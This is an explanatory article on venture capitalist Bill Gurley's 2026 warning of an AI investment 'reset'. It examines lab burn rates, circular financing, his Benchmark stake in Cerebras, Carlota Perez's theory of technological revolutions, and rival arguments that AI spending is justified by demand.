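# Bill Gurley's warning that the AI boom is a bubble heading for a reset

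## What Gurley said on CNBC in March 2026

Bill Gurley is an American venture capitalist best known for his early backing of the ride-hailing company Uber. On 16 March 2026 he told CNBC's *Money Movers* that the boom in artificial intelligence would one day end in a "reset", in which the prices of AI companies would fall, spending would shrink and some companies would fail. He thought the boom was following the usual course of a bubble, with prices and investment rising beyond what later earnings can support, partly because investors hope to sell to someone else. He doubted that the companies building AI could keep spending so much more than they earned, though he did not doubt the technology itself.

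Other investors think demand for AI justifies the spending, while some critics think the spending can never be profitable. They disagree largely about whether the companies that train AI models can earn more than they spend, whether data centres can earn back their cost, and whether lenders and investors will keep providing money.

### How the money moves

Venture capital is money that professionally run funds invest in young companies in return for shares. Most of it belongs to university endowments, pension funds, foundations and similar bodies. Many of the companies fail, so the rare successes have to cover the losses. Gurley told the podcast host Ritholtz (2026) on *MiB* that a firm loses $12 million if it puts that much into a failure, but misses a thousandfold gain if it turns down the next Google. Venture investors therefore tend to fear missing a boom more than losing money in one.

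A venture fund can use a dollar from an endowment to buy new shares in an AI lab, a company that trains its own leading models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The lab needs enormous amounts of computing to train its models and answer customers' requests. It rents much of that computing, so the dollar then goes to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet. The hyperscaler has already paid for the building and the chips, an outlay called capital expenditure (capex), and collects rent on them over the following years. Much of that outlay goes to the chip designer Nvidia, whose revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to *‘Hope Against Hope’ in AI. Nvidia, Washington & Anthropic. ARD #208* (Parekh, 2026).

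The dollar may instead pass through a neocloud such as CoreWeave, a newer kind of company that rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them. *AI泡沫破了吗？*, by the Chinese financial journalist 鲍, describes CoreWeave's method. The company signs a long fixed-price contract with a large customer such as Microsoft, buys Nvidia chips, and puts the contract and the chips in a separate financial "box". It then borrows on Wall Street against the box, so the lenders depend on the customer to keep paying.

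Some of the money never reaches Nvidia. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO S-1 quietly undermines Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026) noted that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it could also run on chips from AMD, Amazon and Google. Other money returns to its source, because a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In an interview that TeamDay's *Bill Gurley on AI Bubbles* summarises, Gurley gave the example of Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI while OpenAI agreed to buy services from Microsoft.

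The lab also gets money from its customers, and if they paid enough, it would not need the endowment's money. Until they do, the lab has a burn rate, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in. Its runway is its cash divided by its burn rate. A company with $10 billion in the bank that burns $2 billion a year can last five years. If the runway ends and no investor will extend it, the lab has to cut what it pays for computing, and the cloud company may be left with unrented chips and perhaps debts.

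### The interview

Gurley said bubbles form when some people get rich quickly and others "come in and want to get rich too". He called these latecomers "interlopers", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune the next day in *Benchmark’s Bill Gurley*. According to Método Viral's *Bill Gurley, Artificial Intelligence, and the reset*, he credited the idea to the economist Carlota Perez, who holds that bubbles form around real technologies.

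Gurley expected that one day "we trip and run out of money on those things", and added, "I do think that moment stands in front of us." According to Mohamed (2026), in the Business Insider article *Tech investor Bill Gurley predicts a 'reset' for the AI boom*, he meant the tens of billions of dollars that start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were raising and the hundreds of billions that the largest technology companies were spending on data centres. The warning therefore covered two groups with very different finances. A start-up that depends on investors can literally run out of money, while a large technology company with a profitable business is more likely to decide that it has spent enough.

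Gurley compared the labs to Uber, which burned about $2 billion a year when he was involved with it. That gave him "high anxiety". Of OpenAI and Anthropic he said "God bless them" and "It's a scary way to run a company." For comparison, Rogelberg cited HSBC's February estimate that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 to pay for the computing it rents, and analysts' estimate that its total cash burn by then would be $280 billion. Spread evenly from 2026 through 2030, the $280 billion would come to $56 billion a year, or 28 times the burn that worried Gurley at Uber. The comparison shows the scale of the losses but doesn't settle much about the outcome, since Uber survived its own and later made a profit.

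His doubt about the wider field of start-ups is easier to defend. In Mohamed's paraphrase, Gurley thought it would be very hard for 30 or 40 AI start-ups, each losing billions of dollars a year, to all become profitable. He said high spending makes it "harder to land the plane" and often means that a business lacks focus. Mohamed does not list the companies, and it is a striking claim that so many have losses on that scale. But the argument does not depend on the exact number. Even if one or two labs did extremely well, much of the investment would still be lost if most of the others failed.

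Gurley also gave advice on buying shares in software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which rent out software by subscription. These shares had fallen sharply because investors feared that AI agents could do the same work more cheaply. Benzinga reported that Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the biggest SaaS companies, had each fallen about 25% since the start of the year. Gurley told viewers to decide what price they would be glad to pay and to "start gobbling them up" when the market got there. He thought complaining on Twitter that the shares were mispriced was a waste of time. "You should be figuring out how you back up the truck," he said.

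Benzinga and Rogelberg both reported this as advice to buy once the reset arrived. Software shares had fallen because investors expected AI to succeed at the software companies' expense, whereas a reset would mean that investors had expected too much of AI companies. A reset could drag software shares down with everything else, or it could help them by easing the fear that had pushed their prices down. Gurley's rule of naming a price first works in either case. He had told Ritholtz shortly before that technology shares were "on sale" and that it was probably wrong to value every technology company as if it had no long-term future, though he added that he was not saying prices had fallen far enough. Neither Rogelberg nor Mohamed mentions whether Gurley owned any software shares.

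Gurley was less worried about jobs than many people in the industry. "I'm not that big of a doomer," he said. He expected "a ton" of layoff announcements and thought chief executives would blame AI for them when the real reason was often that the company was "bloated" or had made mistakes. Rogelberg adds that analysts thought companies such as Oracle were cutting staff to save cash after spending heavily on AI, a motive that fits the rest of the interview. If so, AI spending is causing layoffs even where AI has replaced nobody's work.

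### The headlines

Fortune ran Rogelberg's article under a headline that called the AI bubble "about to burst", and Rogelberg wrote that companies would "soon" have to curb their spending, but Gurley said "one day" at least twice. On the evening of the interview, Torre News' *Bill Gurley on AI bubble* (2026) carried a headline, apparently CNBC's own, that went no further than "a reset is coming". Futurism's *Turn It Off and On Again* called the reset "hard", although it used the same quotations as Rogelberg. A moment that "stands in front of us" sounds like something Gurley expects to see, but none of these reports quotes him giving a month, a year or even a rough range.

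Gurley may not have thought prices had already peaked. He told Ritholtz that "eventually we'll go over the top. We always do."

Gurley had reason to be careful with dates. A decade earlier, he warned of a technology bubble so often that McCombs School of Business' *An Interview with Venture Capitalist Bill Gurley, MBA ’93* called him "the scold of Silicon Valley". When prices of private technology companies collapsed, he admitted to Mathews (2023), in *Benchmark’s Bill Gurley predicted the tech bubble would burst*, that he had expected it five years sooner. His caution makes his forecast very hard to prove wrong. He also did not say how far valuations would have to fall, or how many companies would have to fail, before he would call it a reset.

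In November 2026, Gurley was still asking how long the hyperscalers could sustain their capital expenditure and raised possible accounting problems in what he called the "Bank of Nvidia", according to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Bill Gurley* (2026).

### Gurley's career and his place at Benchmark

Gurley earned a degree in computer science, worked for a little over two years at the computer maker Compaq, and then studied business at the University of Texas. He went to Wall Street as an analyst covering computer stocks, and he told Ritholtz that he made his name there by recommending Dell when it traded at six times earnings. He then worked at Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, where he helped win the lead role in Amazon's IPO, before moving into venture capital and soon joining Benchmark. He said some people call him "the VC Cassandra". He told Ritholtz that he came to venture capital having studied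 the history of investing, which most venture capitalists never do, and he traced his dislike of high burn rates to that study.

Benchmark invested $12 million in Uber in 2011, which the McCombs School of Business ranked among the best investments in Silicon Valley's history. Gurley sat on Uber's board and in 2017 helped push out its chief executive, Travis Kalanick. He has also been a director of Zillow, OpenTable, Stitch Fix and Nextdoor.

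Reports of the CNBC interview called him a general partner at Benchmark, which in 2026 was true only in a limited sense. Mathews had reported in 2023 that he was making no new investments, though at the time he still attended the firm's meetings and sat on ten boards. Benchmark's tenth fund, of $420 million, was the first he had no part in since joining the firm. By early 2026 he was telling Ritholtz that he had decided to "hang up my boots in venture", and TechCrunch wrote in *Bill Gurley says that right now, the worst thing you can do* (2026) that he had moved to Austin and turned to a book, a foundation and a policy institute. *The Gift and The Curse of Staying Private*, an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best, had already introduced him as a former general partner. He has kept ties to Benchmark, however, and The Information reported that he met the founder of Mercor, a start-up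 that hires people to train AI programs, to help the firm win a share of the company. He is best described as a semi-retired partner who no longer picks the firm's investments but still profits from the older ones.

### What Benchmark owns

The most valuable of those older investments is in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that Benchmark first backed in 2016. In early 2026 Benchmark raised $225 million in two special funds to buy more shares, according to Blogshop's *Benchmark Raises $225M In Special Funds To Double Down On Cerebras*, in a financing round that valued Cerebras at $23 billion, nearly three times its valuation a few months before. Cerebras listed its shares on 14 May, two months after Gurley's warning. Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026) valued Benchmark's 8.1% stake at about $3.2 billion at the offer price, twelve times the $268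 million it had invested. Newcomer reported that the stake was worth $5.5 billion by the close of the first day's trading.

Gurley told Ritholtz that he would benefit from Cerebras. That interest conflicts with his warning, because Cerebras earns its money from the spending he expects to stop. Cerebras also depends on OpenAI, one of the two labs he singled out. According to Newcomer, OpenAI agreed in late 2025 to buy billions of dollars of computing from Cerebras over several years and is due to eventually receive about 11% of the company. A scare about OpenAI's finances in the spring of 2026 could have cost Benchmark and Gurley a great deal of money.

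The effect of a reset on the rest of the portfolio is harder to predict. Everything Startups credits Benchmark with investments in Cursor, LangChain, Legora and Manus, and Massinvestor's *VC Benchmark Capital* adds Mercor and Reducto. Most of these companies either sell services to the AI labs or build tools on top of AI models, which makes them the labs' customers, and sometimes large ones. In June 2026 the Benchmark partner Ev Randle said that developers at the firm's portfolio companies each spent $3,000 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to 董's *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*. A reset would help companies that buy from the labs if it forced the labs to cut prices, but hurt them if it made the labs charge more to cover their costs.

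Gurley does have one interest that a reset would serve. Benchmark has kept its funds small while rivals raised billions, and he told Ritholtz that the very large funds would struggle to earn more than average returns. A reset would support that prediction and make young companies cheaper for Benchmark, which likes to invest early.

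## Gurley's argument that real technologies attract speculation

Gurley believes that AI has a bubble because the technology works. "The fact that it's real causes the bubble," he said on 24 February 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Bill Gurley on Running Down a Dream* (2026), three weeks before he spoke to CNBC. He made the same argument in several other interviews that spring and usually credited it to Carlota Perez, whose own view of AI is rather different.

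### From early fortunes to a shortage of money

In Gurley's argument, early fortunes from a technology that works attract the latecomers he described on CNBC, whom he has also called "interlopers and charlatans". In a 31 May 2026 interview with the podcaster Tom Bilyeu, which CEOInterviews.AI transcribes in *Bill Gurley*, he said the gold rush had gone the same way. The newcomers bring in capital faster than customers bring in revenue, and companies come to depend on investors to cover the difference. Eventually the investors stop funding them, and the companies closest to running out of cash fail.

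This sequence can happen even if AI satisfies everyone who uses it. Gurley complained to Ritholtz that people hear the word "bubble" as a denial that AI is real, when "it's the opposite". If investors have put in $2 trillion and AI companies eventually earn enough to repay $1 trillion, the technology would be a great success, but investors as a group would still lose half their money.

Gurley thinks experience has made investors bolder, even though it ought to help them notice when too much money is arriving. He told Ritholtz that the best investors had learned how a few winners keep growing until they are worth trillions, and that firms such as Thrive, Coatue and Altimeter now write private companies cheques that nobody would have written before. In *The Mistakes Even Experts Miss* (2026), an interview for the Knowledge Project podcast, he described a chart of how much leading companies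 had lost before they began to generate cash. Amazon lost two or three billion dollars and Uber about $15 billion, and he expected the AI companies to lose far more. The transcript swaps the speakers' names in places, but Podcast Digest's *Mental Models That Change How You Think* attributes this part to Gurley.

The investor Paul Kedrosky gave another reason in Plain English's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), a podcast episode released the day after Gurley's CNBC interview. Kedrosky said that 19th-century railway builders accepted losses because each expected to be one of the few survivors. He heard the same hope in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that only one, two or perhaps three AI companies would remain. Each company may be reasoning sensibly, but if a dozen spend on the expectation of surviving, most will be wrong.

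Gurley also has doubts about the revenue. Anthropic used to supply its models to companies such as Cursor, which built programming tools on them, and then launched a competing tool of its own. He told Bilyeu that this was a sign of fear, because customers were switching between models, sometimes to free Chinese ones, and a company that only supplied models could not protect its position. Benchmark's stake in Cursor gives him a financial interest in this argument. In the Knowledge Project interview, he said he expected customers to care more about price and switch more often within a few years. He added that heavy regulation could have the opposite effect by leaving the market to a few large companies. That would hurt customers but make the surviving labs more profitable and less likely to run short of money.

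The argument is least developed at the point where investors stop paying. On CNBC Gurley said only that "we trip", without saying what would cause it. Derek Thompson, the host of Plain English, believed AI was a bubble until early 2026, when he began to doubt it because the labs' revenue was growing so fast. He noted that Anthropic had recently reported doubling its annual revenue in two months. If revenue catches up before investors lose patience, the sequence stops before the reset, even if many speculators have joined in. Gurley doesn't deny that this could happen. He told Bilyeu that AI had "real customers buying real products".

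Gurley expects strong companies to suffer as well as weak ones. When the Knowledge Project's host suggested that corrections weed out weak competitors, Gurley agreed but recalled that companies like Amazon took three or four years to start climbing again after the dot-com crash. He compared those years to a "nuclear winter".

### Selling shares before a listing

People used to make fortunes from a company mostly when it went public or was sold. In AI, many have become rich earlier, through what investors call secondary sales. In these sales, an employee or early investor sells existing shares and keeps the proceeds, whereas in an ordinary funding round the company issues new shares and receives the money. An employee who received 100,000 shares when they were worth $1 each and sells them at $300 makes $30 million before tax. The company receives none of that money, so the sale does not reduce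 its losses.

Gurley cited the "huge secondaries" to Bilyeu as evidence that people were already making the quick fortunes his argument describes. He said people were "stuffing billions of dollars in their pocket" at companies whose ability to make a lasting profit was still in doubt. The price in a secondary sale depends on what the buyer hopes the company will earn, so optimistic buyers can make its staff rich years before anyone knows whether the optimism was right.

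The trading firm Jane Street bought Anthropic shares out of the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By mid-November 2026 it stood to gain $35 billion on them, according to a Fortune headline that ran alongside *Will Anthropic IPO investors get Nvidia's message* (Oreskovic, 2026). Stories like this attract people with less money and worse information. Many of them buy through special-purpose vehicles, which pool small investors' money to buy a stake in a single private company. In the interview that TeamDay summarises, Gurley warned that some promoters were selling places in these vehicles without owning the shares. He added that the investments that had returned a hundredfold "were made a while ago".

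The share sales are good evidence that people can get rich quickly and that this is attracting outsiders. They are much weaker evidence on whether the shares are overpriced. Employees sell to buy a house, or because nearly everything they own is in one company, and a professional investor who buys from them usually expects the price to rise. But the sales do weaken an old check on founders and staff. When they had to wait for a listing, they could get rich only after public investors had seen the accounts, whereas someone who has already sold can do well even if the company later fails.

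### Why spending makes profit harder to reach

Gurley thinks too much money damages the business that receives it. This complaint about burn rates is separate from his theory of bubbles and would apply to a badly run company in any year. In the Knowledge Project interview, he gave the example of a $300 million funding round, which forces a company's burn rate up. Investors who put in that much expect the company to use it, so it hires quickly and starts several products at once, when with less money it would have had to choose among them.

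Heavy spending can also make demand look stronger than it is. *Bill Gurley* lists another interview, with the Under 30 Podcast, that has a chapter titled "Bad Economics: Selling a Dollar for $0.80". A company that does this will find plenty of customers, and its revenue will grow as fast as it can hand out dollars, but it loses 20 cents on every sale, so growth increases its losses. To break even, it must raise its price by 25% or cut its costs by 20%. Until it tries, neither the company nor its investors can tell how many customers came for the product and how many for the discount. This helps explain his phrase about landing the plane, since a company built for fast growth has to change its prices, costs and habits at the same time.

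Amazon and Uber both managed it after large losses. The complaint about lack of focus may well fit a start-up with 12 unfinished products, but a lab that spends most of its money on computing for its next model is focused on one enormous bet, even if that bet may be a bad one.

### Perez's theory

Perez set out her theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She found five technological revolutions since the 1770s: the first factories, then steam and railways, then steel and electricity, then oil and the car, and finally computing and communications. Each took roughly half a century or more to spread through the economy and went through the same phases.

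The first half of a revolution is the installation period. It begins with a phase Perez calls irruption, when the technology leaves the laboratory and a few investors back it. Their success leads to frenzy, when financiers take over from engineers, money pours into new infrastructure, and share prices stop reflecting what the companies earn. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the theory on his blog, writes that this "almost inevitably" produces a financial bubble, which bursts. The crash begins a turning point, which, according to Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez’s Deployment Framework?* (2026), pushes governments to regulate and moves capital back towards practical uses. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads everywhere and growth is steadier. Installation and deployment each last 20 to 30 years.

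The internet followed this pattern. The microprocessor arrived in 1971, and computers spread slowly at first. In the 1990s investors funded far more fibre-optic cable and websites than customers needed, and in 2000 share prices collapsed. The cable stayed in the ground, and other companies later used it at low cost.

Railways brought a similar mix of losses and benefits. Kedrosky said on Plain English that the United States eventually abandoned about half the track laid in the peak years of the 19th century, and that a series of financial crashes followed the construction. Yet by 1900 railways made up about 60% of the value of the American stock market. Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* calculates that the $500 million a year invested in American railway bonds in the early 1870s would be $600 billion today, close to what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026.

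The American example does not fit Perez's phases neatly. She dates the age of steam and railways from the 1830s and the age of steel from the 1870s. The crash of 1873 therefore came at the end of her railway age, when the technology should have been mature. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is a much better match. Railways had at least two great bubbles a generation apart, so a technology can cause another bubble after a crash.

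### Perez's own view of AI

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI is part of the computing revolution of the 1970s rather than a new technological revolution. That revolution leapt forward with the internet in the 1990s and may now be doing so again. "A revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution," she writes. By her definition, a revolution needs a cluster of connected inventions, usually with a cheap input that every industry can use and a new infrastructure. AI runs on microprocessors and the internet, which already existed.

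She compares AI to plastics, which changed almost every industry from the 1930s on but did so within the age of oil and mass production. She also cites electricity, which depended on cheap steel for its equipment and long-distance cables. She thinks AI could still help to start a sixth revolution, in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

If Perez is right that AI is a late part of the computing revolution, the crash that normally separates installation from deployment happened long ago, and her theory does not predict another. Some of her readers disagree. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, thinks AI is the core of a new surge that she failed to see coming. If so, the frenzy and the crash are both still to come, but they might be a long way off. An installation period of 20 to 30 years that began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would end between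 2042 and 2052. So neither reading supports a reset in the next few years, unless AI is moving much faster than earlier technologies did.

Perez's timetable is loose. A revolution that began in 1971 and took 50 to 60 years would finish between 2021 and 2031, yet she thinks the best years of the computing age are still to come. She accepts that this revolution has lasted much longer than the others and blames politics. She also complains that capital markets now work "like a global casino", with finance cut off from the real economy. A bubble in AI could easily form under those conditions, but badly governed finance would be enough to explain it, whatever stage the technological revolution had reached.

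Gurley has borrowed Perez's account of how success attracts speculators but left out most of the rest, including her interest in what governments do after the crash. According to Lebdioui (2025), Perez is writing a sequel about how government, business and civil society bring about each golden age. Her website lists Gurley's remarks to Ritholtz among the recent uses of her book, under the name "Ben Gurley", but this doesn't mean she endorses them.

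### How Gurley's worries moved

Gurley gave his Knowledge Project interview the day after Amodei spoke at the DealBook conference in December 2025, though it was not published until June 2026. Amodei had defended circular deals, in which a supplier funds its own customer, with the example of a cloud company that gives a lab money to develop a model costing perhaps $5 billion. Gurley replied that "if you didn't give it to them, they wouldn't spend it". He thought such deals postponed a correction but also made it more likely. They postpone it because the lab has more cash and the cloud company reports more growth, and they make it more likely because the extra spending does not come from the lab's own customers.

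On 4 March 2026 he returned to the subject on a personal finance podcast. According to the notes for Money Rehab's *Legendary Venture Capitalist Bill Gurley on the AI Bubble* (2026), he thinks there is a bubble and that the circular deals "smell like Enron", the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. That comparison may be the programme's wording rather than his. Twelve days later, on CNBC, he focused on the cash the labs and other start-ups were burning.

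Headlines in March had described a bubble about to burst, but by the end of May Gurley sounded less urgent. He told Bilyeu that the wave was very big and that he didn't know when a correction would come. It might take another five years, he said, which would be mid-2031. He still expected one "because the speculative part is showing up".

By November, Jensen Huang had left as chief executive of Nvidia, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. In *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit*, Garfinkle (2026) reports investors as saying that Anthropic's business was intact but the wider AI story was under strain. Gurley gave several interviews, which are collected in *Bill Gurley*. According to the notes to one, he thought Anthropic had built "an extraordinary business". He now worried about its political influence, and his financial doubts had shifted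 towards the companies that pay for the computing.

Gurley called the hyperscalers' spending "gargantuan" and described a chart in which Google's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure, rose for 25 or 30 years and then was negative for the past two. This overstates the decline. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) reported that the second quarter of 2026 was the first with negative free cash flow since Alphabet, Google's parent, listed in 2004. Tom's Hardware's *Alphabet goes cash flow negative for the first time* put free cash flow for the 12 months through that quarter at $53.3 billion. Gurley may have meant quarters. His larger point about spending is better supported, since Alphabet spent almost $45 billion on capital projects that quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and was borrowing and issuing shares to cover the gap.

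His other target was the "Bank of Nvidia", the chip designer's practice of supporting the companies that buy its chips. According to Parekh (2026), in *Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments had reached as much as $164.5 billion by July, on top of more than $7 billion invested in AI cloud providers. Gurley objected to any company that would "use your balance sheet to drive your income statement". A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes, and an income statement shows its sales and profits. If Nvidia uses its own wealth to help a customer buy chips, part of its reported sales comes from its own support. Gurley said a deal is clean when the investment and the purchase are completely separate contracts, but that a company could follow this rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. He admitted that he had not seen the exact terms.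 His concern is a reason to examine the contracts, but he did not claim that Nvidia had broken any rule.

### Housing, tulips and "only real waves"

Gurley has stated his central claim in two ways that mean different things. In the interview that TeamDay summarises, he said that a real technological wave always brings bubble-like behaviour. He later told Bilyeu that "only real waves cause bubbles", a claim he attributed to Perez. This would mean that anything with a bubble must be a real technology, which doesn't follow from the earlier claim and isn't true.

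American house prices rose and collapsed in the 2000s without any new technology for building houses or living in them. Dutch speculators in the 1630s paid the price of a good house for rare tulip bulbs. If houses and tulips count as "real" too, then the word covers anything people want to buy, and we learn nothing about AI from the claim. Kedrosky, who is surer than Gurley that AI is a bubble, told Plain English that past bubbles in American infrastructure had also grown out of loose credit, property and government policy. He thought the AI boom was the first to combine all of these with a new technology.

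Gurley seems to know the distinction. WordSpike's summary of one of his talks lists among his references a recent interview in which Jeff Bezos separated financial bubbles, such as the one that ended in 2008, from industrial ones, such as the dot-com boom. If "only real waves" is shorthand for industrial bubbles, the wording matters little. Most of his argument doesn't need the word "only", because to show that AI can be both real and overpriced, he needs one earlier technology that was both, such as railways or the internet.

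The claim that real technology waves always bring bubbles is more plausible but harder to apply. It rests on a handful of famous cases, and people remember inventions that ended in a crash better than those that spread quietly. It also doesn't predict how large the bubble will be. Charlatans appear in every boom, and their presence proves that some of the money is being wasted. To show that investors as a whole have paid too much, Gurley would need an estimate of what AI companies will earn, and he has not offered one. A long list of failed start-ups would not settle the question either, because venture funds depend on rare successes for their returns.

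### A correction with no date

Gurley's refusal to give a date follows from his view of how markets work. He sits on the board of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and in the Knowledge Project interview he described markets as systems that behave one way for a long time until one variable changes, and then behave differently.

Because the warning has no date, it can come true without having helped an investor. Suppose someone sold AI shares on the day of the CNBC interview, prices then doubled, and a reset took 40% off them. Gurley would have been right, but the shares would still be 20% above that person's selling price. An undated warning can be more useful to a company. A start-up with 18 months of cash can respond by cutting its burn rate, since a longer runway helps whether funding becomes scarce in 2027 or in 2031.

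Because Gurley gives no date for the reset, people could also credit him with predicting a crash that had some other cause. If the labs covered their computing costs from revenue for several years, and AI shares then fell because of a war or a rise in interest rates, that would be a reset of a kind, but Gurley's explanation of it would be wrong. He expects investment to outpace revenue first, and readers can check whether it does in the companies' accounts.

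His advice to ordinary savers fits the longer timescale. He told Bilyeu that it would be "foolhardy" for them to pick individual AI companies at record prices, and that they should hold a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. He pointed out that such a fund already holds a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Someone who expected a crash within months would be unlikely to recommend it, because its owners would take a large share of the losses.

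## Two opposing views: the spending is justified, or it can never pay

Gurley's warning has critics on both sides. Some investors think AI companies are short of computing power and should build faster, while the writer Ed Zitron thinks these companies sell a product that will never cover its costs.

### The case for a shortage

In mid-October 2026, investors were selling the bonds and shares of neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and on 17 October the *All-In* podcast discussed whether the AI bubble had burst. 鲍 reports that Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), blamed the dot-com crash on a lack of customers during the discussion. He argued that companies had borrowed heavily to build networks before enough people were online to use them. In AI, he said, customers wanted more computing than anyone could supply, and chip prices were rising.

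Horowitz had spoken to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, the day before. When he suggested that computing would stay scarce until 2028, Jassy told him the shortage would last longer. The translated transcript also has a milder version, in which supply might recover at the end of 2028.

In public, Jassy has talked mostly about orders. In his April letter to shareholders, he wrote that Amazon was not spending about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch", and cited customers' commitments, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI. Amazon has since raised the year's figure to $220 billion. On the July earnings call, he said that the company could not meet all its demand in 2026, that he expected the same in 2027, and that demand for 2028 was already "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. By 23 October, when a16z released Horowitz's interview with him on its own podcast, Amazon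 had sold all its capacity for 2026, nearly all of 2027's and a large part of 2028's, as 虎嗅's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) reports.

Jassy also thinks Amazon could stop spending in time if demand disappointed. As 叶 reports in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, Amazon commits to a data centre building two years ahead but orders the servers only a few months ahead, and it would not buy servers for a building it could not fill. This protects Amazon better than its suppliers, who would have equipment they could not sell.

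Horowitz's colleague Martin Casado made a similar point about chips when a16z launched its Machine Age Fund, which invests in AI infrastructure, in August 2026. 董 reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建* that Casado recalled the "dark fibre" of the 1990s, cable that companies buried before anyone had asked for it. He said buyers now pay for almost every AI chip before it is made. He had seen auctions for thousands of chips run for days, and resellers charging four times the original price.

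Horowitz thought demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, might grow by nearly 1,000% a year, or roughly a thousandfold in three years. One reason is that an AI agent might use several thousand tokens, while a chat might use 100. But token prices are falling, as Horowitz acknowledged on *All-In*, so revenue would grow more slowly than use.

Nvidia's forecasts are just as bold. In mid-2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data centre would generate $300 billion to $400 billion "in intelligence", according to Podcast Digest. That is six to eight times its cost, though "in intelligence" doesn't specify how much of the value would go to the data centre's owner and how much to its customers. In August Huang committed $500 billion to setting up financing platforms for AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *On theCUBE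 Pod* (2026), so Nvidia is helping to pay for the demand it predicts.

Buyers behave as if computing is scarce. The analyst Nick Patience noted in November that Anthropic had paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip maker Cerebras and rejects Gurley's warning, said in May that railways and fibre ran far ahead of demand, whereas in AI "we're building behind demand", according to Podcast Digest. Cerebras is the most valuable AI holding of Benchmark, Gurley's old firm, and accounts for much of the firm's recent success.

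David Sacks, a venture investor who used to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, said on *All-In* that he could not see how companies that rent out chips would lose while they earned back their costs in about half the length of a typical contract. He would become nervous if earning back those costs took longer.

All these people gain when AI spending grows. Horowitz's firm took in 18% of American venture capital, according to a16z's *David Solomon & Ben Horowitz on Building Organizational Resilience* (2026), and its infrastructure fund invests in companies that would relieve the shortage. Amazon rents out the scarce computing capacity and has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. On the other hand, Jassy can see Amazon's order book, which outsiders cannot, and Horowitz does have reservations about part of the market. He said a16z does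 not invest in neoclouds because the whole business scares him.

Horowitz's fear goes back to Loudcloud, a cloud computing company he co-founded in 1999. Bandwidth was then so scarce that it cost $15 a megabit and buyers had to sign three-year contracts. By 2001 the price had fallen 97%, to 50 cents, and anyone who had borrowed to buy bandwidth was in deep trouble. Horowitz told this story as a warning about debt, but it also weakens his main argument, because the shortage in 1999 was real and the price still collapsed within two years. Amazon's full order book is good evidence that customers want computing now, but much weaker evidence that they will want it in 2029, especially since some of the largest customers pay with investors' money.

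### Selling work instead of software

Many investors think AI companies will be paid to do work that people do now. If the companies could only replace existing software, they would struggle to earn back what they are spending. David George, who runs a16z's growth fund, said on the firm's podcast on 10 September 2026 that the United States spends about 40 times as much on labour as on software, 董 reports. At that ratio, AI companies would match the software industry's revenue by collecting 2.5% of what the country spends on labour.

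Aram Verdiyan, whose firm Accolade Partners invests in a16z's funds, gave health care as an example. The industry spends $60 billion to $100 billion a year on IT, but its billing and other administrative work costs about $1 trillion. He also thought AI had barely started. The average American company spends $12 a month per employee on it, he said, while the top 1% spend $7,000.

The argument makes a good case that AI companies could outgrow the software industry, but it doesn't show how much of the wage bill they could keep. If an AI agent could do work for which an employer now pays $100,000, and three labs sold equally good agents that cost $4,000 to run, competition might push the price to $5,000. The employer would save $95,000, and the labs would receive a twentieth of the wages they replaced. Gurley expects customers to care more about price and switch suppliers more often, which would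 push the market in this direction.

Some market forecasts make little allowance for such doubts. DSHR's Blog (2026) criticised a forecast that put the market at $28.5 trillion, when the American economy was producing nearly $32 trillion a year.

Jassy is as optimistic as anyone about demand, but he thinks most of this market is still out of reach. In his interview with Horowitz he compared demand to a barbell, with AI labs using enormous amounts of computing at one end and companies automating customer service and similar tasks at the other. In the middle are the systems companies run their businesses on, few of which use AI much yet. Jassy expected nearly all of them to do so within five to seven years, but said that inference, the computing a model does to answer a request, was still about ten times too expensive. So Amazon's computing is sold out even though the largest group of possible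 customers finds AI too expensive. If the price doesn't fall as he hopes, demand will continue to depend heavily on a few labs.

### The risk of building too little

George agrees with Gurley that too much money can ruin an ordinary start-up, but he thinks AI labs are different because they can spend it on computing, which improves the product directly and brings in more customers. He said he had never seen this before in his career. If he is right, a lab that spends cautiously may never catch up.

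Sacks offered OpenAI as an example in the spring of 2026. It had missed its targets for ChatGPT's users and revenue, but its heavy spending had left it with spare computing capacity just as demand from businesses and programmers took off. Anthropic had bought less and had to ration its latest model. OpenAI might "end up being right for the wrong reason", Sacks said, according to Finance Watcher (2026). But DSHR's Blog noted in June that OpenAI's adoption by businesses had recently been flat while Anthropic's had soared, so those customers evidently cared more about the product than about spare capacity.

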